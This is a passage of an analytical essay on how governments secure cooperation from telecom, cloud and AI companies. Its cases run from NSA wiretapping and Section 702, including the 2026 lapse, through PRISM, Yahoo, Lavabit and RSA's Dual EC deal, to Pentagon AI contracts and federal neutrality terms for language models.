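The carriers and the administration sought help from Congress. In 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended civil immunity for companies that had relied on the letters, and in July 2008 Congress granted it through the FISA Amendments Act, which added Section 802 to FISA. The attorney general could certify to the court either that a company had not given the help its customers alleged, or that it had acted on a written request stating that the activity was lawful and authorized by the president. The judge then had to dismiss the case if substantial evidence supported the certificate, and could not consider whether the surveillance had been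 legal. The statute did not specify who must have found the activity lawful, so the unusual letter of 2004 qualified like the others. If a certificate was secret, the public would not learn which of the two grounds applied.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had relied on the government's written assurances in an emergency, and would hesitate in the next one if customers could ruin them with lawsuits. A brief defending the law, quoted in emptywheel's *Funny Telecoms Games on Retroactive Immunity* (2009), stressed the companies' "good faith belief" that the programme was lawful. The post objects that the brief relied on a committee report written eight months before Congress passed a significantly different bill. The larger objection is that if Congress forgives cooperation that a judge has just called unreasonable, a company's lawyers have less reason to check whether the next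 request is legal. The suits were also the most promising way to get a court to rule on the programme.

Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. EFF had by then sued the NSA directly, but that suit ended in 2022 without a decision on whether the surveillance was lawful.

The same 2008 law created Section 702, which let the government target foreigners abroad, from inside the United States, without individual court orders. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and the FISA court reviewed them, usually once a year. The government could then direct a provider to help. The NSA used this authority for PRISM, its programme for collecting data from internet companies. A provider could challenge a directive before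 the court, which could hold it in contempt if it ignored an order to comply. The law protected providers that complied from lawsuits. The inspectors general noted that Section 702 gave the government even broader power to intercept international communications than it had used in the wiretapping that Bush acknowledged in 2005. Carriers no longer had to decide whether to trust an official's assurance, because the law now required them to help.

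### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, did not cooperate, and its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, alleged that the NSA retaliated by shutting it out of a contract. His account emerged in heavily redacted court filings that a judge unsealed in October 2007. On February 27, 2001, Nacchio went to the NSA's headquarters hoping to win work on Groundbreaker, a large contract to run part of the agency's computer and telephone systems. The agency also made a different request, which is blacked out in the filings. Nacchio refused because Qwest's lawyers thought the request was illegal.

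The filings give some support to the claim that the NSA made the request and Qwest refused. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, told federal investigators that the NSA kept raising the request at later meetings and was disappointed by the answer. He also recalled that Nacchio had been willing to help if someone could find a legal way to do it. Payne's account does not establish why Qwest failed to get the work, which another bidder might have won on merit.

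No court tested the claim, because it came up only as part of Nacchio's defence against a charge of insider trading. Prosecutors accused him of selling about $101 million of Qwest stock in early 2001 while knowing the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. He wanted to show that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. The judge limited his use of classified evidence, and the jury never heard about the NSA meeting. In April 2007 it convicted him on 19 of 42 counts, which covered about $52 million of the sales. An appeals panel ordered a new trial over an excluded expert witness, but the full court reinstated the conviction in 2009. The NSA declined to comment on Nacchio's allegation.

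The conviction makes Nacchio's account somewhat less credible. The jury found that he had traded on inside information, a form of dishonesty, but it did not consider whether he had invented the meeting. His motive is a bigger problem, because his story of a lost contract helped to explain why revenue he claimed to have expected never arrived. There is also some evidence against a lasting blacklist. In 2007 Qwest won a place alongside AT&T and Verizon on the government's main telecommunications contract, although Nacchio had left by then.

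Qwest's refusal to hand over customer records after September 11, which his lawyer described in 2006, was a separate event and does not depend on any theory of retaliation. If true, the February claim would matter more, because the NSA would have been asking carriers for legally doubtful help more than six months before the attacks that were later used to justify it. What the NSA wanted that day is still secret, so the claim supports only a suspicion.

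### Oversight, speed and secrecy

In *All the President's Spies* (2008), the law professor Jon Michaels argues that intelligence agencies have an incentive to keep partnerships like these informal. Companies hold far more information about people than the government does and face fewer legal limits on collecting it. If an agency obtains the data informally, it can avoid the warrant, subpoena or contract that would alert a judge or a congressional committee. Neither side has much reason to tell anyone, because the agency wants the data and the company wants to avoid its customers' anger. Michaels proposes rules that would require overseers to be told about such arrangements and would give companies reasons to insist on proper procedure.

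The companies that took part in SHAMROCK kept no records of it, and by the late 1960s some Western Union executives did not know what their own firm was doing. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known of the project.

The post-2001 programme fits this pattern less well, because some overseers knew about it. Between October 2001 and January 2007 the NSA's directors gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, 17 of them before newspapers broke the story, and the presiding judge of the FISA court knew of the programme from January 2002. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had suggested stopping it. But members who are briefed in secret can do little with what they hear. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few who knew, wrote to Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme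 because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. After Gonzales testified that congressional leaders had agreed in March 2004 that the programme should continue, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle publicly disputed his account.

Defenders reply that agencies could not have acted fast enough through the ordinary process. Officials told the inspectors general that a FISA application needed extensive paperwork and approval at the highest levels, that the court did not always act in time, and that Congress had not updated the law for new technology since 1978. Hayden believed the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers had it existed earlier. This is a serious argument for the first weeks after the attacks, although FISA already allowed emergency wiretaps before an application and 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after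 a declaration of war. Neither provision would have allowed long-running surveillance without showing a judge probable cause for each target.

By 2004 or 2005, the need for speed was a much weaker argument for bypassing the FISA court. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the government should have moved the programme under the court sooner, as it changed from an emergency response into a permanent tool. The move took officials two years, and the White House maintained that the court's orders preserved the speed and agility it needed.

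Secrecy also hurt the programme itself. CIA officials complained that too few working analysts had access to its results, and that much of the reporting was vague or lacked context. Most of the leads the FBI received had no connection to terrorism. FBI officials still thought them worth pursuing, but the inspector general judged that the programme played a limited role in the bureau's overall counterterrorism work. The classified evidence for that judgment is not public, and the intelligence agencies rated the programme more highly.

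### Section 702 after its expiry

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law for ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress then extended it again, to June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

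A bipartisan deal to extend Section 702 for three years then collapsed. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats feared that he would use the collected data against the president's enemies. On June 11 the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The next day Section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

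The surveillance continued because the FISA court had reportedly approved another year of it in March. Under the 2008 law's transition rules, directives already in force continue until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The companies' protection from lawsuits also continues.

Lawmakers nevertheless worried about the companies. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, told reporters that providers had told Congress in 2024 that the court's approval alone would not be enough for them. He expected telephone companies and firms such as Google to withhold the data unless the statute still shielded them from liability. Some members feared that a company would go to court and stop supplying data while the case was pending. People on all sides of the dispute expected such a challenge to fail eventually, according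 to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Their view has a precedent. In 2008 the FISA court decided that it could still enforce a directive issued under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, even though that law had expired.

As of November 20, the agencies could go on collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters wanted to renew the law before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that a renewal in the new year would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed any renewal without major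 reforms. They have long wanted to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorize surveillance to fill the gap. A provider asked to help under such an order would be in much the same position as the carriers in October 2001, with a president's authorization and no statute that clearly required its help. The part of the 2008 immunity that covers programmes authorized only by the president applies to help given between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, so the provider could not count on it.

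## Cloud and internet companies

Unlike telephone companies, which mostly transmit messages, cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft may store years of a customer's email, photos and documents. Many of these customers live outside the United States, so American agencies can read a foreigner's old emails without help from that person's government.

The carriers helped after September 2001 on the basis of letters, but cloud companies usually received secret, binding directives, first under a temporary 2007 law and then under Section 702. Informal leverage over these companies therefore mostly affects what the law left open, such as how easy a company made the collection, how hard it fought, and what it did without an order.

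### PRISM

In 2014, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) described in detail how the NSA collects data from internet companies under its PRISM program. Officials ask the FISA court to approve only categories of foreign intelligence, such as information on terrorism, and the procedures for collecting it, so the court does not see who the targets are. A company receives its directive first and the details of individual targets later.

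Suppose an NSA analyst learns that a foreigner abroad uses a certain email address to plan attacks. The address becomes a "selector". Selectors can be email addresses or telephone numbers, but not names or keywords such as "bomb". The FBI sends the selector to the company on the NSA's behalf, and the company hands over messages to and from that address until the government withdraws the selector. Government technicians check that the company has sent only what they requested. The NSA receives all the messages, and the CIA and FBI can get copies of some of them.

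This collection includes messages that Americans exchange with targets. FBI agents can search their share of it for a particular American without a warrant, and did so 7,413 times in 2025, down from 57,094 in 2023, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

NSA slides (2013) leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden give the dates when collection from each company began. Microsoft was first, on September 11, 2007, a month after Congress passed the temporary law. Yahoo followed in March 2008, Google in January 2009, Facebook that June and the chat service PalTalk that December. The NSA added YouTube, Skype and AOL between September 2010 and March 2011, and Apple in October 2012.

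According to the slides, PRISM cost about $20 million a year. By mid-2011 it supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702. The rest came from companies that run the main cables. The government estimated that it had 89,138 Section 702 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) takes the 2025 figure from the intelligence agencies' annual statistics.

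### The "direct access" reports

The *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* revealed the PRISM surveillance program on June 6, 2013. The first stories reported that the NSA and FBI were tapping directly into the central servers of nine internet companies, according to Engadget's *Washington Post* (2013), published that evening. KALW (2013) reported that all nine companies denied giving direct access.

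The companies were right that the government did not have direct access to their servers. The phrase came from a slide that described collection "directly from the servers" of the nine firms. The slide's author was probably distinguishing PRISM from cable tapping, not claiming that analysts could browse Google's computers. People briefed on the arrangements told the *New York Times* that the companies had in effect built a locked mailbox and given the government the key. Company lawyers reviewed each request first, and the companies did not send data automatically or in bulk.

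But the mailbox was itself a kind of voluntary help, because the law required companies only to hand over the data, not to make the transfer easy. Google and Facebook discussed building secure portals where the government could leave requests and pick up the answers, and Facebook reportedly built one, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Twitter declined to make access easier, according to the *Times* account that Reason quoted. Twitter is missing from the NSA's list, though its refusal may not be the reason, since most of what it held was already public.

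In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Neither company had known about the copying. The agencies lost some goodwill, and their work became harder because both companies encrypted those links.

### Yahoo's challenge

Before joining PRISM, Yahoo refused in 2007 to obey directives under the temporary law, arguing that the Constitution did not allow the government to read its users' email without a warrant. The law expired in February 2008 while the case was pending, but the FISA court ordered Yahoo to comply anyway. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, cites this ruling as the precedent for the lapse of Section 702 in 2026.

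The government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day, as Feeney (2014) reported from about 1,500 pages of court papers unsealed that September. Marc Zwillinger, who represented Yahoo, wrote when the papers came out that the government had also proposed doubling the fine every week. Yahoo could have paid a constant fine, which would have come to about $91 million a year, but with the doubling it would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. In the bargaining model, a loss L that doubles every week soon exceeds any cost of complying, so Yahoo could hold out only if it expected to win quickly.

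Yahoo began handing over data and appealed. On August 22, 2008, the appeals court ruled against it, holding that this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance did not need a warrant. The government published a version of the opinion on January 15, 2009, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014), but Yahoo's name did not appear in it. For five years, Yahoo's users therefore could not know that it had resisted, and they had no reason to think better of it than of a company that had complied at once.

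With the court's permission, officials also showed other companies papers from the Yahoo case to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The seven companies that follow Yahoo on the NSA's list all joined after Yahoo's appeal failed. Collection from Google began the day before the public version of the opinion appeared. These dates fit the idea that Yahoo's defeat discouraged others from fighting, though Google might have complied anyway.

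At least one other company refused. The ACLU found from a declassified opinion that in 2014 the FISA court ordered an unnamed provider to obey Section 702 directives, which the provider had challenged after the government expanded its surveillance. The daily fine for noncompliance is still $250,000, according to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*. That is trivial for the largest companies, since Google's parent took in more than that every minute in 2024. They have more to fear from a finding of contempt and a fine that increases over time.

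### Lavabit

Ladar Levison, in Texas, was the sole owner of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In June 2013 a federal court ordered Levison to help the FBI record whom one account was in contact with. When he resisted, the government demanded the private encryption keys that protected Lavabit's traffic, which could have exposed every customer. Levison offered to collect the one user's records himself for $3,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and did not want to depend on him for it.

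On August 2 Levison delivered the keys on paper, as 11 pages of tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable electronic copy. He gave in after two days, then closed the company on August 8. He could not tell his customers why, and wrote only that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people". In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, mainly because he had not raised his legal arguments properly at the start.

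Levison faced a much smaller fine than Yahoo, but he had few resources and, for part of the dispute, no lawyer. He also had more to lose by complying, since people paid Lavabit mainly for privacy. He could refuse by shutting down, which Google could not seriously threaten to do. The day after Lavabit closed, another American firm, Silent Circle, shut down its own encrypted email service and destroyed the data because it expected an order, though it had not received one.

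Other companies avoid this choice by collecting less data. In October 2026, the messaging service Signal answered a grand jury subpoena with the only data it had, which was the time a user's account was created and the date it last connected. Apple cannot give so little when it holds the keys to stored data, and its dispute with Britain is partly about this.

### Transparency reports and gag orders

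Companies that had denied giving the government direct access wanted to publish figures to support their denials, but secrecy rules stopped them. Google had published counts of ordinary government requests since 2010. In June 2013, Google, Facebook and Microsoft pressed for permission to include national security orders in their published figures, as Reason's *Tech Giants Lobby for Permission to Reveal Data on Government Surveillance Orders* describes. Google and Microsoft also took the matter to the FISA court.

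A January 2014 settlement with the Justice Department allowed companies to publish the number of orders and affected accounts in broad bands, after a six-month delay. Yahoo reported that FISA orders in the first half of 2013 had sought the content of 30,000 to 30,999 accounts. Congress wrote a version of these bands into law in 2015. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures but lost in the appeals court in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

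In 2016 Microsoft sued over court orders that forbade it to tell customers when police or prosecutors had obtained their data. It had received 2,576 such orders in 18 months, and 1,752 had no end date. In October 2017 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to limit most of them to a year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

The published figures show roughly how much data a company gives up, but not whether it contested any demands or built a special system to speed up disclosure. Customers therefore cannot tell whether the company cooperated reluctantly or eagerly.

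### Which companies the government can compel

Until 2024, Section 702 covered telephone carriers, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to customers' messages. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that a company that had received a directive was not such a provider, and the appeals court agreed in 2023. The government has not disclosed the company's line of business, but the *New York Times* reported that it ran data centres.

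Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It also added "custodians" to the employees and agents whom the government can compel. Hotels and other public accommodations, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. Taken literally, the new wording could still cover a landlord whose office building has a server room, or a contractor who repairs its routers. In testimony to Congress, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who opposes renewing the law without reforms (Goitein 2026), called the result a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

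The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new definition only for the type of company in the 2022 case, and would report on its use every six months. It has since told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that it is keeping this promise. The board's staff wrote the 2026 report, and the board did not vote on it because it had too few members. Outsiders cannot check whether the department is keeping its promise, because both the directives and the type of company are secret.

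In 2024 the government acquired a broad power by statute and promised to use only part of it. In 1947, by contrast, Defense Secretary Forrestal promised telegraph companies protection that no statute gave them. Both assurances depended on the officials who gave them, and Merrick Garland, the attorney general who signed the 2024 letter, left office nine months later.

The wider definition lapsed with the rest of Section 702 in June 2026. One bill in Congress would narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, and another would renew the law unchanged. The government has good reason to want renewal, because 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used information the NSA collected under Section 702.

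### Amazon and WikiLeaks

On November 28, 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, and it moved its site to Amazon's rented servers after attackers flooded its own servers with traffic. On November 30, staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called Amazon with questions. Amazon removed the site the next day, though it had received no order to do so. Lieberman announced the removal and urged other companies to do the same.

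Amazon denied that it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks because of a government inquiry. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service because it did not own the rights to the documents and could not have checked all 250,000 for names whose publication would endanger people. Neither point is very convincing. US government documents generally have no copyright in the United States, and WikiLeaks had so far published only a few hundred of the cables, many of them with names removed.

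Tableau, a smaller company that hosted charts about the cables, was more candid than Amazon. It took the charts down and acknowledged that it was responding to Lieberman's public request. Amazon may have believed that it was applying its own rules, but a call from a committee chairman's office probably prompted it to check them when it did. Lieberman had no power to order the removal, so there was no order to appeal. WikiLeaks lost its host within about a day, faster than a court could have acted.

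### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

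Microsoft disputes this. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection" from its services, but said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. It did not make clear who had turned off Khan's account. Both versions could be true if the court turned it off after Microsoft warned that it could not keep serving a sanctioned person.

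The sanctions formally applied to Khan but not to the whole court, so other American suppliers and banks had to guess how much contact with it was safe. The risk of guessing wrong gave them a reason to withdraw more than the law required. For European officials, the more important lesson was that a decision in Washington could cut off the email of an official based in the Netherlands, regardless of who disabled the account.

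### Israel's Nimbus contract

A government that fears this kind of pressure can write protection into its contracts. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract included a secret signalling system, which Israeli officials called the "winking mechanism".

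The arrangement was meant to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbade them to tell Israel. According to the report, the company would indicate which country was involved by paying the Israeli government a sum based on that country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for an American order (+1) or 3,900 for an Italian one (+39). If the gag order was too strict even for that, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. The report also described terms that barred the companies from suspending Israel's service for breaking their ordinary rules of use.

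Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically false". Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality duties, and Israel's finance ministry denied requiring companies to break the law. The documents are good evidence of what Israel asked for, but not that either company ever made such a payment or would have. A company that made one in response to an American gag order would risk contempt of court, which could harm it far more than losing the contract.

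The ban on suspending service has had a clearer effect. In September 2025 Microsoft, which had not won the Nimbus contract, cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Under the reported terms, Google and Amazon could not have done the same without breaching their contract.

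### European clouds

European governments have mostly responded by looking for local suppliers. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's systems, and expected to spend about €9 million on the wider change in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years.

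American companies have spent much more to keep these customers. Amazon committed €7.8 billion to a separate European cloud in Germany, run by staff in the European Union. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European services. These measures can't remove the problem, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American courts demand data that American companies store abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

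Lost sales have been hard to find so far. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the PRISM revelations would cost American cloud companies between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. But Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, found in 2025 that European providers' share of their own market had fallen from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent, and had stayed there since 2022. The products evidently mattered more to European customers than the risk. Market share changes slowly, though, because moving a large organization off a cloud takes years, and most of the European decisions to move date from 2025 or later.

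## Payments and contracts that buy cooperation

Governments change what companies do by paying for access to something only the company has, buying a product in a form that other customers then receive too, and attaching conditions that cover more than the purchase itself. A sale gives the government leverage only if losing it would hurt the company, so judging that leverage requires comparing the deal's value with the company's revenue.

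### Payments to carriers

In August 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from a leaked budget, that the NSA had $278 million that fiscal year to pay American companies for access to their communications networks. Nextgov's *The NSA Pays Some American Companies for Network Access* (2013) describes two possible effects of such payments. Companies might start to see surveillance as profitable, or the prospect of a bill might discourage agencies from asking for too much. The law already requires the government to reimburse companies' costs. In the bargaining model, a payment that only covers the company's costs gives it no reason to be eager to comply. Still, companies expect to be paid. In 2008 the Justice Department's inspector general found that phone companies had cut off FBI wiretaps over unpaid bills.

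The NSA spent $188.9 million on its AT&T programme in 2011, twice as much as on the next largest company programme, according to Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a joint investigation by ProPublica and the *New York Times*. The leaked documents use code names, but the reporters matched one to AT&T through details such as the repair date of an undersea cable, and former intelligence officials confirmed the match. AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs. In 2011 it began giving the NSA 1.1 billion domestic mobile call records a day.

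By 2013 the programme was also processing 60 million emails a day that passed between foreigners abroad over American cables. Wiretapping law does not cover these messages, and intelligence officials said that companies supplied them voluntarily. Money could have mattered most for these emails, because no order required AT&T to hand them over. An AT&T spokesman said that the company volunteers information only when a life is in danger, which contradicts the officials' account unless the arrangement had changed by the time he spoke. According to SecurityWeek, the CIA separately paid AT&T more than $10 million a year for phone records, also without a court order.

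These sums were tiny for a company with annual revenue above $120 billion. In one document the NSA reminded its staff to be polite at AT&T's buildings because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship". The wider relationship was worth more to AT&T, which won a contract of nearly $1 billion to supply the agency with computers and services in 1985, the year the NSA programme began. Government work had also long brought AT&T benefits besides income, as Fortune (2015) notes in its account of the company's military research. When the Justice Department sued in 1949 to split off AT&T's manufacturing arm, the Defense Department lobbied for a settlement that let the company keep it.

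### Hemisphere

AT&T also sold analysis of its phone records to the police. Under the Hemisphere programme, which began in 2007, drug investigators sent in a subpoena about a phone number and received a report on its calls. Wyden (2023) wrote to the attorney general that the programme's database reached back to 1987 and grew by 4 billion records a day. It included calls that AT&T carried for other companies' customers. The White House drug policy office funded two AT&T analysts at each of three regional police intelligence centres. The analysts could answer in 48 hours, while other carriers took one to three months.

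Most of what is known about how the programme worked comes from *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which reissued it in 2025 with fewer redactions. The newer version still calls the company "Provider B", but the Cato Institute notes that press reports and released documents had already identified it as AT&T. The company developed the programme on its own initiative, and its managers asked the police, as customers, whether they were satisfied with the analysts.

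In 2010 federal lawyers wanted to reword the form that accompanied requests for advanced analysis. The company's lawyer refused, arguing that the government was paying for this analysis under the contract and could not compel it with a subpoena. A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lawyer warned in a 2013 draft memo that the government could not avoid the limits of privacy law by working through contractors, but she thought Hemisphere's subpoenas were valid. The DEA never finalized the memo.

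White House funding for Hemisphere, which gave investigators access to AT&T phone records, peaked at $1.45 million in 2010, about what AT&T took in every six minutes. Because the money went through a regional grant programme, Hemisphere avoided the privacy assessment that direct federal funding would have required. By 2022 the funding had fallen to $270,000, and officials told Senator Wyden's staff that one analyst in Atlanta handled every request. AT&T could have dropped the programme with almost no loss of revenue, but investigators would have lost their fastest source of phone records. The government was therefore paying a company that was willing to cooperate, and the payments gave officials very little leverage over it.

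### RSA and the weak generator

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. RSA, a computer security company, sold BSafe, a toolkit that other developers built into their products. In December 2013, Menn reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made an NSA formula, Dual EC, the toolkit's default way of generating random numbers. He relied on two sources familiar with the contract, which has not been published.

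Dual EC generates random numbers from two fixed points on a curve, and the NSA supplied both points. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking the two and used it, with one sample of the output, to predict all later output, including encryption keys.

Choosing the points differently would have made that secret much harder to know. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces a 2004 email in which one of the people working on the standard wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

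The deal affected more than RSA's customers. RSA adopted the Dual EC formula before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, had approved it. The NSA then cited the formula's early use inside the government to win that approval, according to the longer version of Menn's story in Lincoln Daily News. NIST included Dual EC in its 2006 standard. Many products need NIST's approval before government agencies can buy them, and dozens of commercial software libraries came to offer Dual EC.

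Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST declined to withdraw the formula because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. RSA kept the formula as the default for six more years, until the Snowden documents pointed to NSA sabotage and NIST advised against using it. NIST proposed a version of the standard without Dual EC in April 2014, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the formal removal.

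RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. Its statement, printed by GeekWire, said that it chose Dual EC in 2004, when people trusted the NSA to strengthen encryption, that customers could always pick another method, and that it relied on NIST once doubts arose. The statement addresses what RSA knew and intended but does not deny the payment, and RSA says it never discusses customers' contracts. Several former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company, and that business managers had handled the deal after most of the engineers who might have objected had left. RSA most likely accepted money for a change its managers thought was harmless.

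BSafe and RSA's other developer tools brought in $27.5 million in 2005, so $10 million was equal to more than a third of their sales that year. Of the purchases described here, this one most clearly changed a general product, and most of its users had no way to know.

### In-Q-Tel and the CIA's cloud

The CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 because small start-ups were not interested in government contracts (Smith, 2014). In-Q-Tel is an independent non-profit investor that takes small stakes in companies and pays them to adapt their technology for intelligence agencies. It describes itself as a non-controlling investor that may also take warrants (rights to buy shares later) and a board observer seat (In-Q-Tel, 2024).

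In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a mapping company. Fortune (2025), citing In-Q-Tel, reports that within weeks the Pentagon's mapping agency was using Keyhole's software to support troops in Iraq. Google then bought the company and turned the product into Google Earth. Government money had supported the product, but there is no sign that this made it worse for the public. Still, a small investment can greatly influence a young company, because the company is still deciding what to build and may have few other customers. In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into the data-analysis company Palantir, which reportedly developed its first product with CIA analysts as its main users.

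Amazon was already large when the CIA hired it in 2013 to build a private cloud under a contract worth up to $600 million over four years. IBM bid about $54 million less, according to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013), but the CIA judged Amazon's technology superior. The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over federal contracts, upheld part of IBM's complaint. A federal court ruled for Amazon in October, according to Henderson's *US Court Rules in Favor of AWS Over IBM* (2013).

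The CIA got a copy of Amazon's public cloud, modified where necessary and installed on government premises. Amazon's executives had argued that such private systems were not real cloud services, so the contract changed how the company did business, though ordinary customers kept the same product. The contract also reassured other buyers. According to InformationWeek's *Amazon's CIA Win Hurt More Than IBM's Pride*, it put Amazon level with IBM as a builder of secure systems. The CIA also came to depend on Amazon, and in 2020 it divided the successor contract among five companies.

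### The Pentagon's AI awards and the one-dollar offers

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the announcement (CDAO, 2025), the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military purposes, and the Pentagon would get help from their staff. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that the contracts ran for two years. But when the Pentagon first announced OpenAI's award in June, it committed just under $2 million.

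The companies mostly made separate products for the government and did not change their public ones. Anthropic had already released Claude models for national security customers, and these models refuse less often when given classified material. xAI announced its award together with government versions of its products, which agencies could now buy (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025).

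Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched the price and included Congress and the courts. Google then asked 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI asked 42 cents for 18 months. These deals brought in too little for the government to threaten any company with lost income. The companies wanted a position in a market they expected to grow, and hoped that officials who had got used to one system would renew at a normal price. The government's leverage was its power to deny them those future sales. Agencies, in turn, might find it hard to switch once prices rose.

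### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order against "woke AI" that is the basis for the Energy Department's contract clause. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model's answers must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

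Suppliers can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing information to the agency, such as the standing instructions they give a model. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the breach, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

Formally, the terms cover only the model that an agency buys. A company could satisfy them by changing the instructions for a government version, which takes little work. If agencies began to judge how a model had been trained, the company would have to train a second model or change the one everybody uses, and most companies would change the shared one. There is little evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in their models within four months of the order, but conservatives had complained about chatbots long before it. Public ridicule was enough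 to make Google pause its image generator's pictures of people in February 2024, within weeks of launching the feature, after it depicted America's founders as black or Asian.

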